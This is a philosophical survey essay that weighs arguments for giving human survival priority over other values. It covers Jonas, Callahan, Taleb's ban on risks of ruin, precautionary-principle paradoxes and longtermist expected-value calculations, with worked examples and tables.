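Theis objects more generally that Jonas never proves that things have value simply by existing, partly because he never makes clear what he means by "being". An organism's existence may be better than its nonexistence, at least for the organism. It is much harder to say what this would mean for a rock, unless one thinks that a god had some reason to create it. Jonas officially does without theology, but Theis suspects that the biblical idea that humans are made in the image of God is behind some of what Jonas says about human beings.

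Tiarsmith objects that even if nature is full of purposes, the capacity to have purposes makes evil actions possible as well as good ones. A torturer exercises this capacity as much as a nurse does. So it may be valuable only because of what people can do with it. If so, it isn't good in itself, and Jonas's argument fails.

The example of the newborn is harder to dismiss, since hardly anyone who found an abandoned baby would wait for a philosophical argument before picking it up. But someone with no feeling for babies could observe the same breathing and not notice any demand. The example suggests that some normative claims, such as "people ought to look after helpless children", are more certain than any theory that might support them, but it doesn't show that such claims follow from facts about breathing.

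The baby also already exists. Jonas accepts that a child has no right to exist before it does, so he needs to explain how responsibility for this child extends to the future of humanity. According to Theis, he answers that humanity begins again with every birth, so each birth also involves responsibility for humanity's continuation. This seems too quick, because the parents of the last generation could raise their children lovingly and meet all their needs even if none of those children had children of their own.

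At times Jonas comes close to assuming his conclusion. He calls the imperative "groundless itself", because no commandment could have required anyone to invent human beings. They came about by chance, and now that they exist, he says, they are committed to continuing. This amounts to saying that humanity should continue because it already exists. In a later paper Jonas argued more briefly that people intuitively recognize the value of responsibility, so they ought to preserve the only beings known to be capable of it. He admitted that this was not really a proof. It is probably the best version of the argument, because many people share the intuition and can act on it without accepting his account of metabolism.

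### Consulting fear before hope

Jonas thought that people should work out what to protect by imagining losing it. He called this the heuristics of fear, and argued for it on the grounds that "we know much sooner what we do not want than what we want". In 1972, for instance, he asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them want to learn. Many people would recoil, even if the drugs worked and were safe, and so discover that they care about children having motives of their own. This works even when the scenario is unlikely, as long as people can imagine it.

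The fear Jonas had in mind differs from the ordinary fear of nuclear war, which people feel without philosophical argument and which he thought would do much to prevent such a war. He was more concerned about gradual catastrophes, in which growing production, consumption and population push nature past some threshold. The people who cause such a disaster may die before it arrives, so they have little to fear for themselves. Jonas therefore gives them two duties: to imagine what might happen to later generations, and to let themselves be moved by what they imagine.

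He also argues from this that decisions should, as a rule, give the bad prognosis priority over the good one, because the stakes are so high and our power to act now exceeds our ability to predict the results. Dinneen notes that people generally credit him with laying the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, which recommends caution before the evidence of harm is conclusive.

The method for discovering values doesn't support the rule for making decisions, though. Imagining a disaster with a one in a billion chance can show someone what they care about just as well as imagining one with even odds, but the unlikely disaster is a much weaker reason to ban something. Theis adds that experts often make contradictory predictions, and that Jonas pays too little attention to what technical progress could do for people. There can also be a bad prognosis both for allowing something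 and for banning it. Research on dangerous viruses might cause a pandemic, and a ban on it might leave everyone without a vaccine when a natural pandemic comes along.

Jonas's strictest rule is that nobody may ever make the existence or the essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action". He accepts that people cannot avoid gambling with one another's interests to some extent, since almost everything they do affects somebody else. He even allows a statesman to risk a whole nation's existence in war to avert an intolerable evil, but not to achieve a great improvement, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He thinks most new technology promises improvement rather than rescue. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, accordingly presents the rule as a check on "unlimited trust in technological progress".

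On this view, it is wrong to risk extinction for a 0.1% rise in global GDP. Many people would agree, but the ban applies whatever the probability, to a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as much as to a one-in-ten chance. Jonas gives survival absolute priority, and his only support for this is the claim that humanity must exist.

### The precondition argument

A simpler argument does not rely on Jonas's metaphysics. Nothing that people value, such as music, justice, science or friendship, can be realized if no one survives, so survival comes before all of these.

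The premise is roughly true of human values, though other animals would still have lives that matter, at least on Jonas's view. But "comes before" can mean either "is a precondition of" or "is more important than". Survival comes before music in the first sense, since nobody can play the violin unless they are alive. It doesn't follow that survival is more important than anything it makes possible. Air is also a precondition of music, but it isn't the purpose of music, and an orchestra shouldn't spend its whole budget on ventilation. Survival is also a precondition of everything bad that people do, and Tiarsmith acknowledges that at least some preconditions of morality are neutral between right and wrong.

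A simple calculation shows what the premise does support. Let V be the total value of humanity's future if humanity survives, and suppose that the future has no value if it doesn't. A new technology would add B to that value but bring a probability p of extinction. Ignore every other risk. The expected value is V without the technology and (1 − p)(V + B) with it, so using the technology has the higher expected value whenever

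B > pV / (1 − p).

If p is one in 40 million, the technology has to improve the future by slightly more than one part in 40 million. That could be an enormous amount, depending on how much value the future would hold, but it is finite. So even if all value depends on survival, an expected-value calculation implies that a large enough benefit would justify the risk. Giving survival absolute priority requires the further claim that it matters more than everything it makes possible combined, and the fact that survival is a precondition is no reason to believe that. That fact also doesn't determine how large p may be, which depends on B and V.

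Tiarsmith, who rejects Jonas's metaphysics, defends a more sophisticated precondition argument in reply to the philosopher Jan Narveson. Narveson argued in 1967 that whether there will be people in the future is a matter of preference, not morality. He used promising as a comparison. People ought to keep their promises, but have no duty to make as many as possible. Similarly, he argued, they ought to treat whoever exists well, but have no duty to make sure that somebody exists.

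Tiarsmith replies that no moral principle can be neutral about its own existence. If a principle doesn't entail that it will be valid in the future, it isn't unconditionally valid now. So anyone who accepts any obligation must also accept an obligation to ensure "the permanence of ethics".

But a principle can be valid when there is nobody for it to apply to. "People ought to keep their promises" would still be true in a century when nobody made any. Similarly, firefighters' duty to put out fires doesn't give them a duty to keep fires going. Narveson's position is therefore consistent, though it may be hard to like.

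### The tyranny of survival

Daniel Callahan, a philosopher who co-founded the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, agreed that survival is a precondition of every human achievement. In *The Tyranny of Survival* (1973), he warned that this makes survival a dangerous value, because if it overrides everything else, people can use it to excuse almost anything. During the Second World War, the United States put Japanese Americans in camps in the name of national survival. The Nazis appealed to the survival of the Aryan race, and the South African government defended apartheid on similar grounds. Callahan also criticized people who wanted to stop carriers of genetic diseases from having children, or to deny food to countries that did not control their populations. He thought that if survival were possible only through degradation, there would be no moral reason to pursue it.

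Callahan defended individual freedom, but he also thought that societies have to limit what individuals can demand. He objected to treating survival as a value that settles the question by itself. When the book came out, a reviewer for Kirkus Reviews found two oppositions in it, one between survival and individual rights and another between "selfish individualism and public morality".

One could fairly object that a real threat to all of humanity would be different, since many of his examples concern the survival of a nation or a supposed race, and the threats were often exaggerated or invented. But people who believe that everything is at stake sometimes misjudge whether it is. If survival has absolute priority, a false alarm will seem to justify the same measures as a real threat until somebody finds the mistake.

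Van Rensselaer Potter, the cancer researcher who popularized the word "bioethics", wanted people to worry more about survival. In an article on Darwin, he quotes Darwin's prediction of "a secure future of great length", which Darwin based on the fact that no cataclysm had ever desolated the whole world. Potter did not share this confidence. But in *Global Bioethics* (1988) he distinguished mere survival from acceptable survival. People who merely survive have food, shelter and enough children to replace themselves. Acceptable survival also involves health, dignity and human rights, in poor countries as well as rich ones. This is a more attractive goal, but it combines several values, so it cannot be the one value that comes before all others. A government that pursued it would have to decide how much dignity to give up for how much safety, and putting survival first was supposed to settle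 that kind of question.

Jonas can answer Callahan in a similar way, because his imperative protects *genuine* human life. A population kept docile by drugs would not meet that standard, however long it lasted. So a government that degraded people to save them would violate the imperative.

In the 1972 lecture, however, Jonas holds that humanity ought to continue even if there is always an excess of unhappiness over happiness, and "even of immorality over morality". In the book he says that what matters most now is keeping open the "horizon of possibilities" that comes with the existence of the species, rather than any particular image of man. He seems to think that a degraded humanity, unlike an extinct one, might recover. That is reasonable, but it puts bare existence first, so the word "genuine" gives little protection against the bargains Callahan worried about. If existence and genuineness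 matter equally, the imperative can't settle cases where a government can protect one only by endangering the other. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as genuine. Theis asks who has the authority to do that, since Jonas never spells it out, and warns that the idea could turn into an ideology.

Jonas's politics make these worries more serious. In 1972 he had complained that elected governments respond only to present interests, since "the non-existent has no lobby". In the book he suggests that democracy may be unsuitable, at least temporarily, for imposing the sacrifices the future requires. He reluctantly compares forms of tyranny, sees advantages in communist central planning, and considers whether leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good, as in Plato's "noble lie". Chernilo finds this hard to reconcile with Jonas's experience of losing his freedom in Nazi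 Germany. If governing oneself is part of a genuinely human life, rule by experts would damage the kind of life it was meant to save. Chernilo also asks how much Jonas could demand of people who are too poor to live decently now and may need the resources he wants to keep for later.

Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the passages about tyranny as an example of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes an ugly future so that people will restrain themselves while they still have the choice. Jonas partly supports this reading when he says that a free system is morally preferable to an unfree one, even if the unfree one would serve some important interests better. But he adds the condition that the free system must be able to protect itself from its own excesses, and he doubted that existing democracies could. In a 1992 interview with *Der Spiegel* he still suspected that democracy,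 with its short-term outlook, was not the right form of government in the long run, and he took it for granted that individuals would have to give up some freedoms. So he probably meant at least part of what he said about tyranny.

### How this view ranks the four risks

Jonas would put the extinction risk first, regardless of the other three problems. Even if the first problem on Sunstein's list were certain to kill two million people instead of 200, Jonas's rule would still give priority to the one in 40 million chance of extinction, at least if human activity caused that risk. If the risk came from an asteroid, no one would be gambling with humanity's existence, so Jonas would have to rely on the more basic claim that humanity ought to exist.

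The rule provides no way to rank the other three risks. If 200 million people died, humanity would still exist, so the rule would not apply unless the disaster also ended genuine human life. Jonas thought the older duties of justice and charity still hold in everyday life, so he could use those to compare the remaining risks, but his argument for the existence of humanity gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

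Extinction is also worse under the precondition argument, if the deaths are otherwise equally bad, because only extinction removes all the value that later people could have realized. How much worse depends on how much value would be lost. If the alternative involved enough certain deaths, the ranking could change.

In both arguments, a great deal depends on whether anyone survives. If a catastrophe killed nearly 8 billion people but spared a few thousand, who then slowly rebuilt everything, humanity and every value that depends on it would be preserved. Neither argument shows why those deaths would be so bad.

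## The view that risks of ruin must never be traded for ordinary benefits

Jonas forbade gambles with humanity's existence because he believed humanity must exist. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader known for his books on rare events, used the mathematics of gambling to argue for a similar ban. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that a society should never accept a risk of ruin, meaning a loss from which it could not recover, in return for ordinary benefits. They think this holds however large the benefits and however small the risk.

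Taleb and colleagues present the ban as a version of the precautionary principle, which many governments endorse in a much weaker form. According to the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to see this as more than a truism, because no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before recommending cost-effective measures. Taleb and colleagues drop the condition about cost. They think nobody should take an action that might do severe global harm to health or the environment until its proponents have shown with near certainty that it is safe.

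### Harm that stays local and harm that spreads

Taleb and colleagues would apply this rule to very few decisions. They ask whether the harm from a mistake would stay where it happened or spread through a connected system, and whether the size of the harm has a thin or a fat tail. Human weight has a thin tail because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so no single person adds much to the total weight of a large crowd. Wealth has a fat tail, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. When harm has a fat tail, the largest event can outweigh all the others, and a long quiet record is weak evidence of safety. For example, economic data looked so stable from the 1980s until the 2008 financial crash that people called the period "the great moderation".

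The ban applies only to harm that can spread and has a fat tail. For other risks, Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis. They treat small-scale nuclear power this way. A meltdown could do great damage, but researchers have studied the risks at length and the damage would be far from global. They would apply the ban to nuclear power used on a large enough scale. They also exempt vaccines, and antibiotics as long as their use stays limited.

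Taleb and colleagues apply the ban in full to genetically modified crops. These plants can cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two, and modified maize reaches almost everyone who eats processed food. Taleb and colleagues think the selective breeding that farmers have practiced for thousands of years was safer, because each change began in one place and a harmful one would usually die out before it spread. Supporters reply that modified crops could reduce hunger and malnutrition, and cite golden rice, which contains a precursor of vitamin A. Taleb and colleagues compare the argument about hunger to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty.

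This comparison assumes the point in dispute. Everyone knows how Russian roulette kills the player, but Taleb and colleagues say much less about how a modified crop could cause a comparable disaster for humanity. They answer that evidence of ruin always comes too late, which is true and a good reason not to wait for an accident. But applying the ban still requires some test for whether ruin is possible, and the ability to spread irreversibly isn't enough. Rabbits spread across Australia and nobody has eradicated them, but Australian farming survived.

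### One hundred gamblers and one gambler

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb argues that economists misjudge risks of ruin. Suppose 100 people each gamble in a casino for one day. If the 28th loses everything, the 29th can still play, and the group's average result gives a good estimate of the casino's edge. Now suppose one person gambles for 100 days. If that person loses everything on day 28, they cannot play on any of the remaining days.

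Suppose that each day's play carries a 1% chance of losing everything and otherwise increases the player's money by 5%. If 100 people play for one day, about 99 gain 5% and one loses everything, so the group gains nearly 4%. Someone who plays for 100 days and stakes everything each time has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of avoiding ruin and finishing with 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times, the original stake. The average result is about 48 times the stake, even though nearly two out of three such players end up with nothing. After 1,000 days the average would be higher still, but only about one player in 23,000 would have any money left.

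Taleb credits the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann with showing how economists came to confuse the two kinds of average. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Peters points out that players can get the group's average only if they share their winnings, which is often impossible. Humanity is like the single gambler because there is no second Earth whose people could make up for the loss of this one.

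The contrast is real, but it is an argument against maximizing expected money, which expected utility theory does not require. The gambler can treat all 100 days as one choice and, like the farmer who refuses the coin toss, give poverty as low a value as they like. A critical blog post, *Taleb’s Curious Views On Probability*, adds that the difference between the two calculations is well known, and denies that the presence of ruin makes cost-benefit analysis flawed.

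### How small risks add up

According to Taleb and colleagues, anyone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability 1. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

The first claim is true if the risk stays the same. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. But suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls by 1% a year as people learn to handle the danger. The yearly risks then add up to 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, and the chance of surviving forever is about e^(−0.1), or 90%. In general, as long as no single year is certain to be fatal, repeated exposure makes ruin certain exactly when the yearly risks do not fall fast enough to have a finite sum.

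The table adds a third pattern, in which the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the first year, 1 in 2,000 in the second, 1 in 3,000 in the third, and so on.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| Falling by 1% a year | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000, divided by the number of the year | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0 |

In the third pattern the risks have no finite sum, so ruin is certain in the end. Yet for more than 10⁴³ years, a society facing this pattern would be more likely to still exist than one facing the second pattern. It would be strange to prefer the second pattern because of what happens after that. Since humanity cannot last forever, people can affect only how long it lasts and how good that time is.

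Taleb partly agrees. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends judging a risk by how much repeated exposure would shorten the life expectancy of whatever faces it. This is sensible because riding a motorcycle, smoking and flying one's own plane can each look tolerable and still add up to an early death. But life expectancy is finite, and technology can raise it as well as lower it, so the measure allows trade-offs. Suppose humanity faces a constant extinction risk of one in a million a year, which gives it a life expectancy of a million years. A single additional extinction risk of one in 40 million would shorten that expectancy by about nine days, so a technology that carried this risk but added ten days would be worth it. Taking the same risk a hundred times a year would cut the million years to fewer than 300,000. Repetition is therefore a good reason to limit the total risk a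 society takes, but it doesn't justify banning every individual risk.

### Ten dollars on the other side of the road

People regularly risk ruin in their own lives. Stefánsson gives the example of someone who crosses a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, even though a car might kill them. Death is irreversible, so if no ordinary benefit could justify a risk of irreversible loss, crossing the road for the money would always be a mistake.

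Taleb and colleagues answer that pedestrians look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. Individuals will die anyway, while a society can try to last almost indefinitely. They call it an "ego trip" to compare risking one's own life with risking civilization. These points explain quite well why extinction is far worse than a single death. But if the pedestrian may risk an irreversible loss for $10, irreversibility alone can't rule out trade-offs. The ban must then depend on how much more a civilization is worth than a person, and any finite difference, however large, would lower the acceptable probability without making it zero.

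Taleb and colleagues' argument requires the loss to be infinite. They argue that harm which lasts forever is infinite, so multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives an infinite harm, which no finite benefit can balance. This gives survival absolute priority, but it also lets tiny probabilities override every other consideration. A choice between a vaccine that would save a million lives and one that would save a thousand would depend only on which was less likely to end the world, even if the two probabilities differed only in the thirtieth decimal place.

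They do not accept this in practice. They treat some risks as "practically of probability zero" and write that, where tails are thin, a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not very worrying. That is sensible, but it contradicts the argument from infinite harm, which implies that even a 10⁻⁴⁰ probability of ruin is infinitely bad.

This view faces the same problem as Jonas's rule, because doing nothing can also bring ruin. Cass Sunstein, in *Precautions & nature*, objects that the strongest versions of the precautionary principle condemn the steps they require, because regulation always creates risks. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop draft, applies a similar point to climate change. High emissions might devastate the planet, but deep cuts could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear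 war. If such outcomes were infinitely bad, both policies would have infinite expected losses, and comparing those losses would give no reason to choose one policy over the other. Rendall concludes that precaution makes sense only if the loss is enormous but finite, because then it matters which policy is more likely to end badly.

Taleb and colleagues would rather remove a source of danger than add a remedy, because remedies have unforeseen side effects. This is often good advice when people create the danger and can stop. Quarantine also follows it, because it removes the connections through which a disease spreads. But removing the danger from an asteroid would require adding a new and possibly dangerous technology to deflect it.

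### Whether caution can have a cut-off

Repairing the rule by ignoring negligible risks is harder than it sounds. Martin Peterson defined catastrophe by a threshold of utility and set out several requirements for a catastrophe-averse decision rule. In *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion* (2002), he proved that no rule can meet all of them and concluded that people should give up "rigid" catastrophe aversion, including some versions of the precautionary principle.

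In 2006 Peterson went further and argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent. His version of it recommends the act that is less likely to cause a catastrophe, provided that the possible catastrophes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, and that the difference in likelihood is large enough to matter. He proved that this conflicts with other principles of rational choice. Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends the precautionary principle, admits that his own account implies Peterson's version, but rejects one of the other premises of the proof. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, also objects to the argument. Stefánsson replied with a new proof that drops one of Peterson's conditions and weakens another to avoid these objections.

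Suppose a regulator ignores any difference in catastrophic risk smaller than one in a million. Policy A carries no risk. Policy B carries a risk of 0.6 in a million and brings larger benefits, and policy C carries a risk of 1.2 in a million and brings larger benefits still. The regulator prefers B to A and C to B, because both differences in risk are small enough to ignore. But the difference in risk between A and C is too large to ignore, so the regulator also prefers A to C. Whichever policy the regulator chooses, it prefers one of the others.

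The regulator could instead ignore a catastrophic risk whenever its total size is below some cut-off. This avoids the circle, but ten pesticides might each fall below the cut-off and together exceed it. A regulator that approved each one on its merits would end up with a combination it should have rejected. According to Stefánsson, the only way around this is to evaluate together all the policies or products the regulator will ever consider, which is not feasible.

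Steel takes such results to show which principles of standard decision theory a defender of precaution has to reject. This response is consistent, but it has a serious drawback if the rejected principle is the one that rules out circular preferences. People who refuse every trade-off avoid the problem, as do people who weigh each risk in proportion to its probability. The problem arises for people in between, where most people would probably like to be.

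### Rules between the extremes

The maximin rule selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Applying it to every decision would be absurd, because almost any activity could end in death. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, limits the rule to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Sunstein also allows the rule in some cases where regulators cannot assign a probability to a catastrophe, but he wants them to consider what society would give up to avoid it. These limits remove most of the absurdity, but they also exclude many of the hardest cases, because people care a great deal about the gains from a technology that could cure malaria, for example.

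A less drastic rule suits people who can put the probability within a range. Suppose that the chance of a climate catastrophe is between 10% and 20%, and that its utility is −100, compared with 0 if it doesn't happen. The expected utility of doing nothing is then between −20 and −10. As Stefánsson explains, the "maxmin expected utility" rule judges each option by the lowest figure in its range, here −20, so it would justify giving up as much as 20 units of utility to remove the risk. This extra caution disappears once people know the probability.

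The economist Graciela Chichilnisky thinks the axioms of expected utility theory are themselves at fault, because they make choices insensitive to very unlikely events. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) replaces them with axioms that require sensitivity to both rare and frequent events. The resulting criterion has the form

W = λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (a term for rare catastrophes),

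where λ is between 0 and 1. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) apply this approach to asteroids and global warming. They calculate that people who went by expected value would do nothing to avoid extinction from either, and argue that a limit on how bad the worst outcome may be gives a more plausible answer.

In a simplified version, the second term could be the utility of the worst possible outcome. If each death counts as −1 and λ is 0.99, a one in 40 million chance of 8 billion deaths scores 0.99 × (−200) + 0.01 × (−8 billion), or about −80 million. The certain death of 200 people scores −200. A large enough benefit could still outweigh the catastrophe, so survival doesn't have absolute priority. But the score would be almost the same if the chance were one in 40 trillion, which brings back the problem of minute probabilities.

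The climate economist Martin Weitzman still used expected utility but argued that the possible losses might have no limit. If there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10 units of welfare, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on without end, each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions under which something similar happens in climate economics, because limited data cannot rule out extreme outcomes. William Nordhaus replied that this would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damage and improbably complacent governments.

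John Broome, a philosopher and economist, questioned the assumption that losses can be unlimited: "We are a finite species living on a finite planet." If the series above stops at a loss of one trillion, the expected loss is only 12. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which Taleb wrote with colleagues, cites the dismal theorem to show that analyzing trade-offs is an error when existence is at stake, but that conclusion no longer follows from the theorem if losses are capped. The rare outcomes may still account for most of the expected loss, as they do in the capped series, so Weitzman could be right that they deserve most of the attention.

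Rendall instead defends a ban on the grounds that estimates of tiny probabilities are unreliable and that people may take apocalyptic gambles too lightly if they calculate each one separately. A society might therefore do better in the long run by ruling such gambles out. To avoid paralysis, the ban would cover only a few dangers with a well-understood cause, such as nuclear war and extreme climate change. This is probably the best argument for something like Taleb's conclusion. But people who adopt a rule because it usually has good results have no reason to keep it where it clearly doesn't, so this rule gives survival very high but not absolute priority.

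### A theorem or a value

Taleb often argues that rationality requires putting survival first. An Econlib review of his book *Skin in the Game* quotes him as saying that actions can be rational but beliefs cannot, and that whatever hinders the survival of an individual, a tribe or a larger group "is, to me, irrational". In the online notebook *Opacity*, he also argues that "dread risk" fears, which psychologists have called irrational, are extremely rational under a more realistic model of probability.

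However, an individual's survival can conflict with a group's. For example, a dying man of ninety could improve his own chances by taking a cure that endangers everyone else. Taleb would tell him not to, because he considers the ruin of a larger group worse, since its members together have more life expectancy to lose. This view is plausible, but it is a moral claim about whose years count and doesn't follow from any theorem about gamblers.

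The argument also depends on values at other points. To assess a risk, Taleb first asks of the thing exposed to it "how long a life we wish it to have". Taleb and colleagues say the harm of total destruction grows to infinity because people value the future that would be lost. They deny deriving an "ought" from nature, fairly, since they use nature's long record only as evidence of what is safe. That evidence helps estimate how likely extinction is, but someone still has to judge how bad it would be.

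One argument comes closer to proving that survival must come first. A trader who goes bust loses all past profits, so anyone who wants to be rich in the long run must avoid going bust. More exactly, a gambler who maximizes the long-run growth rate of their money acts like someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. That logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so the gambler will never accept any chance of losing everything.

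That result is correct for someone with that goal, but death doesn't erase the good already in a life the way a ruinous bet erases a gambler's unspent winnings. If a violinist dies after forty years of concerts, the audiences have still enjoyed them. Extinction would likewise prevent everything good that might have come later without undoing what came before. Anyone who applies the gambler's utility function to humanity therefore assumes from the start that ruin is infinitely bad.

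### The four risks

Taleb and colleagues would put the extinction risk first, regardless of its low probability. The mass-death risk is harder to place. If the 200 million deaths came from something that spreads, such as a virus, they would probably treat it as a risk of ruin, because nobody could be sure it would stop there. If the toll could not go higher, they might leave it to cost-benefit analysis along with the two smaller risks, although they also say the principle should protect "a significant segment" of society.

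The simplified version of Chichilnisky's criterion ranks the four by their worst outcomes, with extinction first, followed by mass death, the even-odds risk and the certain deaths. Gardiner's conditions for maximin do not hold, because the government knows all the probabilities.

In Sunstein's example the government can eliminate each problem, but real governments can usually only reduce a risk. They might spend enough to cut the chance of extinction from one in 40 million to one in 80 million, and then spend more to halve it again, without reaching zero. If survival has absolute priority, every new sum must go to the extinction risk as long as it can lower that risk at all, and the 200 people who are certain to die will never get any help.

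## The view that survival matters because of what is lost without it

The precondition argument does not settle how bad extinction would be, because that depends on how much value the future would hold. Many philosophers start from that question. They think survival matters because of something else, such as the lives people would go on to lead, and that the value of what would be lost determines how much risk a society may take.

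Mogensen's survey *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) observes that the deaths alone can't explain why extinction seems special. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference is that others will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters. Some point to the happy lives that future people would lead. Some want to conserve humanity itself, as people conserve other valuable things. Others think the living need successors to give their own projects a point. Still others deny that being outlived matters much, and think extinction is bad mainly because everyone alive would die.

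### The well-being of future people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought that killing the last 1% made a much bigger difference, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilization began only a few thousand years ago.

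Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, quantifies this. Suppose that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for the whole billion years, and that after the 99% war the survivors would need a thousand years to return to that number. The war would then mean the loss of a little under 8,000 billion years of human life, while killing everyone would mean the loss of more than 9 billion billion, over a million times as many.

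Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length, assuming a population of only one billion and excluding anyone who might live in space or as software. If a government can cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. Including future lives adds 10¹⁶ / 10⁶ = 10¹⁰, or 10 billion. Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should normally prioritize reducing such risks, though he offers this as a rule of thumb and accepts that morality has other ends.

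The calculation treats a future life as equal in value to a present one. It also assumes that humanity, once it escapes the present danger, will certainly last a billion years. Thorstad points out in *High Risk, Low Reward* that many people who stress the value of the future also think humanity is in grave danger. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the danger stays that high, something else will probably destroy humanity soon after it escapes the present danger, so there is much less future to save.

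In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the centuries to come is then v(1 − r)/r, which is the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% and of 999 centuries if it is 0.1%. At Bostrom's figure of a billion lives per century, four centuries contain 4 billion lives, and a one in a million cut in this century's risk saves 4,000 of them in expectation. The table adds to each figure the 8,000 living people the same cut saves in expectation.

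| Future lives counted | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by one in a million |
|---|---|
| None | 8,000 |
| 20% risk in every later century | 12,000 |
| 0.1% risk in every later century | About 1 million |
| A billion years of certain survival | About 10 billion |

Thorstad also considers futures that get better. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth only half as much as the present century when r is 20%. At the same r and without growth, lowering the risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

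The best way to defend both a high present risk and an enormous future is to argue that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and each of the next five, and 0.1% per century after that. The one-in-a-million cut then saves about 330,000 future lives. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall like this, and it would have to stay low for hundreds of centuries to have such an effect. Counting future people could therefore raise the 8,000 by half or multiply it by more than a million, depending on a forecast that nobody can make with much confidence.

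Future people could also subtract value from the world if their lives are bad. Mogensen notes that Parfit, in his last years, wrote only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, because of the suffering in their lives. Todd May takes the idea seriously because of what people do to animals. Most animals would probably survive a pandemic that killed every human, so humanity's effect on them belongs in the calculation too.

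### How caution can count against survival

A chance that the future will be terrible matters more to someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Pettigrew argues that such a person should sometimes prefer to hasten extinction.

The argument uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which allows caution that expected utility theory does not. Suppose a birdwatcher enjoys every new species equally. She is certain to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The gamble has a higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but refusing it seems reasonable. In Buchak's theory, one values a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by some function of the chance of getting at least that much. If the function squares the chance, the gamble is worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, so the birdwatcher chooses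 the certain 49.

Pettigrew imagines a Happy Future Fund, which works for a long and happy future, and a Quiet End Foundation, which works for painless extinction. A donation to either changes the probabilities by small multiples of a tiny amount ε. Donating to the Happy Future Fund makes a long miserable future slightly more likely, because its work may make the future long without making it happy. The changes in probability in the table are Pettigrew's, and the chances and utilities are added here for illustration.

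| Future | Chance now | Utility | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10% | 100 | +3ε | −2ε |
| Middling | 50% | 10 | +2ε | −2ε |
| Extinction within a century | 39% | 1 | −6ε | +6ε |
| Long and miserable | 1% | −100 | +ε | −2ε |

In expected utility, a donation to the Happy Future Fund gains 214ε and one to the Quiet End Foundation loses 14ε. Squaring the chances reverses the order. Raising the 99% chance of avoiding the miserable future by ε raises its square by about 1.98ε, while raising the 10% chance of reaching the happy future by ε raises its square by only about 0.2ε. Avoiding the miserable future therefore gets about ten times as much weight as reaching the happy one, so the Happy Future Fund now loses 92ε and the Quiet End Foundation gains 321ε.

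In a 2019 lecture, Buchak used the same theory to conclude that a donor choosing between preventing extinction and improving the health of people now alive is morally required to try to prevent extinction. This probably differs from Pettigrew's conclusion because extinction is the outcome to avoid when no worse outcome is considered, and Pettigrew considers a worse one.

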